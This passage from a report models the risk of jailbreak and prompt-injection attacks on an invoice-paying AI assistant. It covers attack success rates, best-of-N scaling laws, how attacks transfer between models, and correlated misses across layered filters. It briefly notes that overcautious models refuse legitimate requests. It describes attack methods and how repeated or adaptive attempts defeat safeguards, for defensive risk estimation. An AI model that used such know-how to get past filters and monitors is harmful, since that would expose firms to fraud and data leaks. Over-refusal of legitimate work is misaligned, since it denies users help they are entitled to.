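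| Tulu 3, final version | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

Query counts can miss large differences in the computation an attack needs. Templates succeeded within ten queries almost as often against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smaller one, but needed nearly three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate. The gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much against the larger model. Much of that increase comes from the extra computation needed to run a larger model.

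The ranking of models can also change with the attack. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, was harder to break than the original by rewriting or templates. But the gradient-based attack succeeded against it 67% of the time, compared with 36% for the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the safety training used attacks written in ordinary language, whereas the gradient-based attack produces text unlike anything in that training. The ranking also changed with the amount of computation used. Under the rewriting attack, the original model was more robust than the SafeRL version at low computation, but this reversed at higher computation.

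A real attacker can choose among the three attacks. With ten queries, the best choice against the original model is rewriting, which succeeds 98% of the time, and the best choice against SafeRL is templates, which succeed 83% of the time. SafeRL is still the safer model against this attacker, despite its weakness against gradients. That weakness would matter more if the firm added a filter that blocked the templates and the rewritten requests. A risk model should therefore use the highest of the curves at each query budget and treat it as a lower bound on the attacker's success rate, because a better attack may exist. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not try attacks adapted to a defence, and "not reached" means only that ten queries were not enough.

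A full theory would give the chance of success as a function of effort, and the curves come closer to that than a single success rate does. But they cover only tiny amounts of effort. Running the gradient-based attack on all 200 requests took about 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. If the processor costs $2 an hour to rent, that is at most 10 cents per request. This would not deter a fraudster who hopes to steal $5,000, and a 20-fold difference in cost would hardly change the decision. Nasr and colleagues make a similar point when they contrast cryptography with defences that a cluster of processors can break in a day. Measuring effort by computation also leaves out factors that may matter more to a criminal, such as the skill needed to design an attack, access to the model's weights and the risk of getting caught.

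An average over 200 requests can hide large differences between kinds of request. With templates, the computation needed for 50% success against SafeRL was about five times higher for some kinds than for others, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least. A modeller who relied on the average would therefore overestimate the computation needed for cybercrime requests.

### The figures that developers publish

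Developers report their own tests in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety. OpenAI published one, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on October 7. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol's robustness was 99.99% against direct injection by the user and 97.13% against indirect injection through outside material.

The firm's fraudsters use email, so the indirect figure applies. It implies an attack success rate of 2.87% and an expected loss of $287,000 a year, compared with $1,000 using the direct figure.

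Neither amount is a forecast, because both could be too high or too low. The attacks come from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, which is probably better at injection than the average fraudster, and that would make the estimate too high. But OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, an earlier model, on GPT-Red's attacks and reports that this made it highly resistant to GPT-Red. OpenAI continued this kind of training with GPT-6. A model trained against one attacker may do worse against others, which would make the estimate too low. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the published figure which effect is larger.

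OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the family's most capable model, also includes an outside test. Astra withstood 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The security firm Gray Swan tested both models on 1,810 attacks selected from its own contests. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's result is better evidence of progress than the GPT-Red score because OpenAI did not write the attacks. The 99.79% and 8.5% figures, both for Astra, also show how differently one model's robustness can be described.

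GPT-5.6 Sol has more published figures to compare. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own results, and Schneier's benchmark also includes the model.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | How the tester counted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks by GPT-Red (TechRepublic) | Share of attacks | 0.05% |
| Indirect attacks by GPT-Red (TechRepublic) | Average rate | 3.77% |
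| Benchmark of indirect attacks (Schneier) | One attempt | 3.1% |
| Benchmark of indirect attacks (Schneier) | Within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan's selected attacks (OpenAI) | Within 15 attempts | 27.0% |

Most of the spread comes from the type of attack and the number of attempts. The 3.77% and 3.1% rates are fairly close, considering that different people chose the attacks. At those rates, the firm's expected losses would be $377,000 and $310,000 a year.

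The two sets of results no longer agree when a buyer uses them to compare models. In OpenAI's indirect tests, attacks succeeded slightly less often against the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%), than against Sol. In the benchmark that Schneier reported, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. A firm that wanted the safest of the three would choose Luna on the first set of results and Sol on the second. An average success rate per query and a success rate within 15 attempts need not rank models in the same order, and the attacks also differed.

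Some comparisons favour newer models because of how the test prompts were chosen. For one jailbreak test, OpenAI collected prompts that attacking programs had written to defeat its earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, while GPT-6 Sol refused 85.8% and Astra 97.3%. OpenAI says that the older models' low scores were to be expected and do not represent real use. The newer models' high scores were also to be expected, and do not represent real use either, because the prompts were not written to defeat them. However, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training. Astra also improved on a separate test in which the attacker could respond to the model's answers, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

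Training works against known types of attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one type that GPT-Red discovered succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A high success rate can therefore go out of date quickly, and a low one can too once attackers have had time to study the model.

The model itself may be replaced sooner than that. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, six weeks after the October figures for GPT-6 Sol. A firm whose supplier switches models automatically could be relying on a test of a model it no longer uses.

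### What a risk modeller would need

A success rate is much more useful with the counts behind it. If a developer reports a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, the modeller needs to know how many scenarios the tester used, how many attempts were made in each, and how often those attempts succeeded. An average of 8.5% could mean that attacks have a moderate chance of succeeding in every scenario, or that they succeed almost every time in a few scenarios and never in the rest. If the firm's invoice task resembles one of those few, the average greatly understates the firm's risk. How the success rate grows with more attempts also depends on which of these is true.

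The modeller also needs to know what the attacker knew about the defence, what feedback the attacker received, how much computation and human time went into the attacks, and whether the developer had trained the model on similar attacks. A 1% success rate after a month of work by experts is much more reassuring than 1% on a list of old attacks. A comparison of the judge's scores with human scores on a sample of trials would let the modeller correct for the judge's mistakes.

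Published tests often cover a different system from the one the customer uses. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other safeguards it adds in production, so its products should be harder to jailbreak than the models it tested. Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards switched on. The customer's assistant also has its own instructions, tools and filter, so the customer would still need to do some testing even if the underlying model had been tested perfectly.

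Finally, the modeller needs to know how much useful work the model did under the same settings. OpenAI notes that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. If a stricter assistant passed so many genuine invoices to staff that the firm's annual saving fell from $500,000 to $350,000, the attack success rate would have to fall by 1.5 percentage points to make up the difference.

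## Projecting test results to many attempts and several defences

A red team might try each attack 100 times, but a determined attacker can try it 10,000 times. The red team may also have tested the firm's filters one at a time, although an email has to get past all of them. In both cases the firm has to use its test results to calculate a figure that nobody has measured. The result can change more than a hundredfold depending on how the firm assumes successes and failures are related.

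### An average rate is not enough

Suppose a language model complies with 1% of harmful requests on a single try. If every request has the same 1% chance on each try, and the tries are independent, the share of requests that succeed at least once in 100 tries is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Now suppose that 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. The success rate on a single try is still 1%, but it stays at 1% after 100 tries of the same request, because repeating a request that never succeeds doesn't help.

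In general, each request has its own chance of success per try, p, and

share that succeed within N tries = 1 − average of (1 − p)ᴺ

After many attempts, most of the requests that still haven't succeeded have a per-attempt success probability p close to zero. A long-range forecast therefore depends on how many such requests there are, and a short test provides very little information about them.

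The firm's expected loss from false invoices is the same in both cases, because each false payment costs $5,000 however many came before it. The difference matters when the first success does all the damage, for example if an email gets the assistant to send out the firm's client list. It also matters when a fraudster can practise on a private copy of the assistant until something works.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two defences on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. SAGE, which tells the model to judge each request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of individual tries, while a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. Over 100 tries at each of 100 harmful requests, attackers succeeded roughly 20 times against SAGE, spread over 12 requests, and roughly 440 times against the classifier, concentrated on 10 requests. The paper's explanation is that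 SAGE's verdict comes from the same random process as the model's answer, so every try is a new chance of a wrong verdict. Counts of 12 and 10 requests are small enough to be noisy (in a similar test, a second run changed the count from 15 to 8), so the result doesn't show that the classifier is better. But SAGE's single-try failure rate, about 20 times lower than the classifier's, gave it no such advantage in the number of requests that attackers got through in 100 tries.

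### Laws for repeated random tries

Several researchers have looked for a formula that uses the results of a few hundred tries to predict the success rate after thousands. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, studied an attack that makes random changes to a request, such as to its capitalization, until one version works. Within 10,000 tries per request, it succeeded on 89% of 159 harmful requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude complied with 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unchanged.

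If ASR(N) is the share of requests that succeed within N tries, the results roughly followed a power law,

−log ASR(N) = a × N⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict the rate at the end of each test, after 10,000 tries for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. For the models that turned out easiest to break, the predictions were consistently too low.

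A power law is surprising here because, for any single request, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially and therefore much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, proves that the average follows a power law only if there are enough very hard requests. Specifically, the density of requests with a given p must be proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ as p approaches zero. The easy requests succeed early and the harder ones remain, so progress slows. This also explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues had noticed. The success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law because the attack could break every request within the budget, so there were no hard requests to slow progress.

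Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the distribution of p. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. For large N this gives

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N⁻ᵅ

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A more practical version starts from the rate measured after n tries:

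ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)ᵅ

If attacks succeeded on 60% of requests within 100 tries and α is 0.5, the estimate for 10,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1, or 96%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B with three attacks and two judges. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.0 points because it assigns zero chance of success to any request that failed all 100 tries. They also found that the best attack can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters were less successful than attacks written by a specially trained model on the first try, but more successful by the fifteenth.

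The Beta distribution doesn't always fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* used a version that allows for some requests being impossible, and fitted it to tests of SAGE on three models. The fitted version gave success rates of 55%, 19% and 9% after 100 tries, but the measured rates were 67%, 22% and 15%. Because it didn't reproduce the data it was fitted to, the researchers drew no conclusion about larger budgets. Some requests succeeded on nearly every try and many others only rarely, and no single Beta curve has that shape. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that one common way of fitting the curve can also put too much weight on the hardest tasks, which distorts the forecast.

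Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that success can rise much faster when the attacker adds text specially optimised to break the model. They propose

1 − ASR(N) ≈ C × N⁻ᵛ × e^(−μN)

where C, v and μ are constants. The value of μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the formula reduces to a power law. If even the safest request has a 1% chance of success per try, μ is about 0.01, and over 1,000 tries the exponential term alone cuts the share of unbroken requests by a factor of more than 20,000. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, showed this faster rise under attack, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to the power law.

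Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and the exponential crossover. In Biroli's model, which borrows from the physics of glass, each request has a barrier E and succeeds on a given try with probability e^(−E). The barriers roughly follow a normal distribution across requests, so

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − average of exp(−N × e^(−E))

Under this law, the exponent grows slowly with the number of tries. In Biroli's data it rose from 0.1 after two tries to more than 2 after several hundred. The exponential phase also appeared, but Biroli attributes it to the limited number of requests in the test. In any finite list, eventually only the hardest request is left, and the chance that a single request keeps failing falls exponentially with the number of tries. A longer list delays the exponential phase. This explanation fits Biroli's tests but does not prove that the same thing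 happened in the tests by Halder and colleagues.

The full model has five parameters: the average and spread of a model's basic resistance, the average and spread of its susceptibility to random changes, and the correlation between the two. Biroli fitted them for five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For two Qwen models, the fit used up to 100 altered versions of each of 400 requests and predicted the results for 10,000 versions. Its estimates of the share of requests still unbroken were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' method.

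However, these forecasts required more answers than the 10,000 tries they predicted. Biroli collected 300 answers to each of the 100 versions, or 30,000 per request. Most of the tests also added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an outsider can't do. And when people checked a sample of one model's answers, they found only 14% of those flagged by the main automated judge to be harmful. The forecasts held up under a stricter judge, but the absolute success rates depend heavily on which judge is used.

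### Extrapolating a single test

Suppose attacks on the firm's assistant succeed on 0.1% of requests on the first try and on 5% within 100 tries. These two measurements are just enough to fit Hughes and colleagues' power law, Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution, or a normal distribution of barriers like Biroli's.

| Tries | Power law | Beta distribution | Normal barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
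| 100 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 13% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 20% | 51% |

All three match the measurements exactly, but at 10,000 tries the highest forecast is two and a half times the lowest. If the assistant could read 100 confidential files, the first leak of each cost the firm $5,000, and attackers tried 10,000 times to get each file, the firm would lose about $100,000 under the Beta distribution and $255,000 with normal barriers.

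The laws give different projections because they treat the requests that failed differently. Under the Beta fit (α about 0.04, β about 41), the median request succeeds about once in a billion tries. With normally distributed barriers, it succeeds about once in 15,000. A test of 100 tries can't distinguish these rates, although only a request with the first rate is effectively safe.

The easiest way to choose between the laws is to run a longer test on fewer requests. At 1,000 tries, the rates predicted by the Beta distribution and the normal barriers differ by about eight percentage points, and a sample of 200 requests would measure the rate with a standard error of about three points. That should usually be enough to rule out one of them, but it would not show that the other is still accurate at a million tries.

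### Forecasting the worst query

A developer with millions of users may care less about the average success rate than about the most dangerous query anyone will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates this worst case with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods larger than any on record.

A query that has never produced a harmful answer still has some probability of producing one, which the researchers can measure by asking repeatedly or by reading the probabilities the model gives to each word. Let Q(n) be the probability that a query must exceed to be among the most dangerous 1 in n. Jones and colleagues found that the tail often follows

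−log Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

where c and k are constants. They fit this line to the ten most dangerous queries in a test and extend it. Suppose the threshold is 0.03% for the top 1 in 100 queries and 1.8% for the top 1 in 1,000. The logarithm has halved, from about −8 to −4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the threshold will be about 14% for the top 1 in 10,000 and 37% for the top 1 in 100,000.

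In the main experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tried to predict the worst from a small sample. Across all settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the worst ones. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

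A factor of ten is a large margin of error for a budget, though it may be good enough to decide whether a model needs more work. The forecast depends on just ten queries, so an unlucky sample can make it inaccurate. Jones and colleagues also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test. This assumption is more plausible for ordinary users than for attackers, who can change their queries in response to the model's answers.

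### Attackers who learn from failure

Like the Good–Turing estimate, the laws fitted above assume independent and identically distributed trials, so every try at a request has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. This assumption holds for a program that makes random changes and ignores the results, but not for a fraudster who reads the replies or for automated attacks that use each refusal to improve the next prompt. Biroli explicitly excludes attacks of that kind from the model.

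If an attacker's tries are random, a run of failures suggests that the request is hard. In the Beta example above, the average chance of success on the next try is 0.1% at the start and falls to 0.03% for requests that have failed 100 times. For an attacker who learns from failures, the chance may instead rise with each one.

Suppose a fraudster has a 0.1% chance of success on each of the first 100 emails, then works out from the failures what the filter detects, and has a 20% chance on every email after that. The chance of at least one success in the first 100 emails is 9.5%. A forecast that assumes a constant chance per email gives 10.4% for 110 emails, but the true figure is 90%. The first 100 results contain no sign of the jump, so no statistical method could have predicted it from them.

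An attacker who learns won't necessarily succeed faster. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, rewriting sometimes did worse than ready-made templates. The defender can also learn, and if the firm notices repeated attempts and blocks the sender or changes the filter, each try may be less likely to succeed than the last.

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four types of attack, including some that refine their own prompts or generate new ones from the most successful. It models success as a function of the attacker's computing resources, using a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Such a curve can summarise how a known attack performed against a known model. The level at which it flattens may reflect the limits of that attack more than the model's resistance, since an attacker who stops making progress can switch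 to another method.

The attackers' tools also improve. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If a firm tests its assistant with this year's attacking model and keeps the assistant for two years, it should therefore expect attacks to succeed more often over that time, even if nobody invents a new type of attack.

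### Three filters and a shared cause

The firm could try to make up for a weak assistant with several filters. Suppose it installs three, and each misses 5% of hostile emails. If the misses are independent, the share of emails that get past all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

or one in 8,000. The true figure is higher if the filters tend to miss the same emails.

When several safeguards fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Three pumps might all stop because they share a power supply, and three filters might all miss an email because none can read text inside an image. A standard model uses the beta factor (unrelated to the Beta distribution), which is the share of each component's failures that come from a cause that also defeats the others. If each filter misses 5% of emails and the beta factor is 20%, then 1% of emails get past all three filters for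 the shared reason. The other misses, 4% for each filter, are treated as independent and coincide in only 0.0064% of emails (0.04³), so the total is still about 1%.

Without any assumption about dependence, the share of hostile emails that get past all three filters could be anything from 0 to 5%. It is zero if every email is caught by at least one filter, and 5% if all three miss exactly the same emails. It can't be higher, because an email has to get past each filter to get through. The following table applies these figures to the firm's 2,000 hostile emails a year, assuming that every email that gets through leads to a $5,000 payment.

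| Assumption | Share that gets through | Successful emails a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 0.0125% | 0.25 | $1,250 |
| 20% of misses have a shared cause | 1% | 20 | $100,000 |
| Identical misses | 5% | 100 | $500,000 |

If the filters all missed the same emails, the loss would cancel out everything the assistant saves. The shared cause also limits what the firm can gain by buying more filters. A fourth filter that misses 5% would cut the rate to one email in 160,000 if the filters failed independently, but about 1% will still get through if the shared cause defeats the new filter too.

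Filters can fail together even when they share no parts or training data, because some emails are harder to detect than others. Suppose 10% of hostile emails are well written, and each of three filters misses half of those and none of the rest. Each filter then misses 5% of hostile emails overall, and for any particular email the three decisions are independent. But 1.25% of hostile emails (0.1 × 0.5³) get past all three, which is 100 times the 0.0125% found by multiplying the three overall miss rates. Repeated attempts raise the same problem, because an average success rate doesn't show the differences between requests.

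Dependence between layers matters much less when every layer has to work. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives invented figures for a care robot whose three layers work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. If the layers are independent, all three work 78.7% of the time. Without that assumption, the figure is still at least 77.0%. In the firm's case, where protection fails only if every safeguard fails, the probability of failure could be anywhere from zero to 400 times the figure calculated under independence.

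The care robot example also shows how to avoid the assumption, which is to measure each layer on the cases that have already passed the layers before it. The firm could send 10,000 test emails through the first filter, send the 500 that it misses through the second, and send whatever remains through the third. If the second filter missed 40% of what it received and the third missed 60%, the share that got through would be

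0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.2%

This is exact for the test emails, whatever the reason for the overlap. It requires a large test, because only 200 of the 10,000 emails would reach the third filter. Touzet and colleagues say that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. Once analysts have measured or estimated this dependence, they can model it, for example with a Bayesian network.

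### Tests of layered defences

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap between safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. Yang tested a set of fixed rules and four language models acting as judges on 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions would together miss 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. The fixed rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent.

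The overlap between two safeguards can also be written as a correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the individual miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. For Yang's two judges, ρ comes out at about 0.43. Yang also converts each result into the number of independent layers that would do equally well. On this scale the two judges are worth about 1.3 layers and the rules plus a judge about two.

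A buyer who compared safeguards one at a time would not see how much each adds to the others. Yang's extra rules cut the share of dangerous actions that the rules missed on their own from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a person as misses. But they caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. For the firm, a simple check against a list of known suppliers might add more protection than a second AI filter with a better score.

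Yang tested fixed collections of actions that nobody had adapted to the safeguards. On one outside collection, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions even without an attacker, because they weren't written for that kind of task. An attacker who knew the rules could probably do more damage, and Yang warns against treating near-independence between the layers as protection from someone who looks for actions that both miss.

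Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, and tested each separately on 100 harmful requests against attackers who knew the defence. As a baseline, they ran the same attack twice with no safeguard. The results of the two runs had a correlation of 0.62, since some requests are easier to get answered than others. They could not distinguish the correlation between any pair of safeguards from this baseline. Allowing for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the association between safeguards other than the guard classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful text. Much of what looks like a shared weakness in the safeguards may therefore come from differences in the difficulty of the requests.

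The experiment also revealed a problem with testing safeguards separately. The attacker writes a different prompt to defeat each one, so two safeguards can both fail on the same request even if no single prompt gets past both. The formula above requires the same prompt for both, and even then it may not describe the assembled system, because one layer can change the text that the next receives. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled system, more attacks succeeded than the separate measurements implied, in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The separate measurements also implied that the system would refuse 60% of a set of harmless requests, but it refused 83%.

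The results also changed with the attacker. The guard classifier cut the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%, but a second attack succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. A correlation measured against one attacker is therefore weak evidence about another. If the firm can run only one test, it should attack the whole system, because the result doesn't depend on any assumption about how the layers overlap.

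### Attacks that transfer and models that firms share

Using different models in different layers should reduce the overlap, but attacks developed on one model often work on another. Feng and colleagues tested a model trained to write attacks on Llama-3-8B. Within 1,000 tries, its attacks succeeded on at least 99% of requests against the closely related Llama-3.1-8B and on 72% to 75% against GPT-4.1-mini, a different company's model. Random changes to letters succeeded even more often against GPT-4.1-mini, so the two models need not share a specific weakness, but the attacker still needed no access to GPT-4.1-mini's weights.

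Transfer is less reliable when an attacker has few tries. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised attack text using the weights of one open model, then sent it to Qwen3-8B, which they treated as closed. The text succeeded on 15% of requests within ten queries. That rate is high enough for a criminal who can send the same text to thousands of companies.

Many of those companies have probably built their assistants on the same few models. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, about ten companies will have one, and the number will almost never exceed 20. If all 1,000 use the same model and a new attack works on either all of them or none, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will be breached at once. If the companies are divided equally among five models that fail independently, there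 is about a 5% chance that at least 200 will be breached in the same year.

A single firm can't see this risk in its own figures, because its chance of a breach is 1% in every case. An insurer that covered all 1,000 firms would see it. At $300,000 per breach, expected claims are $3 million a year. A reserve of $6 million would nearly always be enough if breaches were independent, but if the firms shared one model, the insurer would need $300 million to survive a year in which all of them were breached. The firm might also suffer from other companies' breaches, for instance if its suppliers use the same assistant and a fraudster takes over their email accounts to send it invoices. The hostile emails would then come from senders the firm trusts, at a time when the attack is known to work.

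## Probabilistic models built on expert judgement

Tests show the firm roughly how its assistant and filters respond to a given set of emails, but not how many fraudsters will write to it, how hard they will try, or how closely a published test resembles the firm's own invoices. Engineers who lack such data often ask specialists for probabilities, a practice known as expert elicitation, and combine the answers in a model.

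Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapt this practice to AI in six steps in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They model harm that people do with the help of AI, such as cyberattacks, not attacks on AI systems. Using the method for the invoice assistant extends it to a problem on which they did not test it.

### From scenarios to a distribution

The first step is to choose scenarios, each defined by an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The standard lists in cybersecurity yield 560 combinations, so Murray and colleagues keep only those that are plausible, historically common and likely to change with AI. They accept that this selection favours familiar attacks, but think it reasonable for a forecast of the next 12 months. The same approach would be riskier for prompt injection, because attackers have found important new channels within a single year.

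Next, the analyst splits each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. This is the firm's formula with the total number of attempts split into the first two factors. The chance of success is usually a product of probabilities, one for each step the attacker has to complete. Single steps are easier to estimate than a whole attack, but each expert may picture a different attack, and their combined estimates may then not describe any possible attack.

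Some attacks offer alternative routes. In the firm's fault tree, a hidden instruction worked 6% of the time and a forged invoice 4%, so the chance that at least one worked was 9.76%. An analyst who also allowed a 2% chance for tricks missing from the tree would get

1 − (0.94 × 0.96 × 0.98) = 11.6%

Specialists call the extra 2% a leak term. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. An analyst can use a leak term to account for unlisted attacks, but still has to guess its value.

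The third step is to estimate a baseline, the risk without AI. The analyst builds it from incident reports and crime statistics, and a specialist reviews it. To test the review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is an encouraging sign that reviewers can catch large errors, but one expert and three numbers are very little evidence.

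The fourth step is to choose indicators, which are measurable results that give evidence about a factor. Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks, because they are cheap to run on every new AI model. In the fifth step, experts answer conditional questions, such as how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain kind of malware if a given task is the hardest that its AI can solve. The answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty form a curve, which the analyst can use to make an estimate for a model that doesn't exist yet.

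For the invoice assistant, the indicator could be a published attack success rate. The firm might ask what share of hostile emails would lead its assistant to pay if attackers beat the underlying model 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test.

Murray and colleagues collect estimates from experts with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons as a group and then revise. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The format is meant to reduce overconfidence. A single risk model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work.

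The last step turns the answers into distributions and combines them. Probabilities get a Beta distribution. Quantities with no natural upper limit get a related one called PERT, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m, a highest value b and a mean of

(a + 4m + b) / 6

Say an expert thinks the firm will most likely receive 1,500 hostile emails next year, but could receive anywhere from 500 to 8,500. The mean is 2,500, so a firm that budgeted for the most likely number would understate its expected loss by 40%.

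In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for every factor from these distributions, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. Each run uses one expert's answers, so an expert who is pessimistic about every factor stays pessimistic throughout the calculation. The results form a distribution of expected annual loss, which reflects the experts' uncertainty about averages but not the random variation from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that it probably understates the risk where rare, enormous losses matter, and would model those losses separately.

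### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. One scenario is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand payment. Its baseline is

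10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

They checked the ransom part of this figure against the criminals' incomes. It implied that each gang member made about $210,000 a year before costs, which they found plausible. Scaling it up to all such criminals gave about $600 million a year in ransoms, compared with the $813 million that the firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. A check like this would reveal a tenfold error, but probably not a 50% error.

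Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to help estimate how much AI adds. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each of them. In the group discussion, the experts gave reasons that no benchmark covers. Some argued that AI could not remove the main obstacle to joining a ransomware gang, which is getting accepted (one gang, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin). Others expected newcomers to work alone with old published code.

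The human experts covered only that scenario. For the other eight, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts also predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by a factor of more than ten.

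In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. Invoice fraud had the largest relative increase, which suggests that the firm should expect more hostile emails whether or not its assistant gets easier to fool. The estimate fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall looks like an artefact of their ranges, which were narrower than the baseline's. Narrower ranges lower the average when the baseline has a long upper tail.

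The table gives the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware against smaller companies, assuming that the criminals use the best AI of October 2025.

| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 3.7 | 12 | 58 |
| Attacks per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Total annual loss | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |

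The top of the range for total loss is about 200 times the bottom, and the human experts disagreed with one another more than the simulated ones did. If the firm's own estimate had the same relative spread around $100,000 a year, it would range from about $9,000 to $1.7 million. A loss at the low end would be trivial, but one at the high end would be more than three times what the assistant saves. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They hope that publishing the numbers will show experts where they disagree.

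These models account for attacks on AI in only one place, the assumption that criminals can use all of the AI's capabilities despite the developer's safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the chance that a criminal gets past the safeguards, but leave this factor out because determined attackers could still jailbreak even leading models. Including it would require a jailbreak success rate for real criminals, which no published test provides.

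### A small Bayesian network

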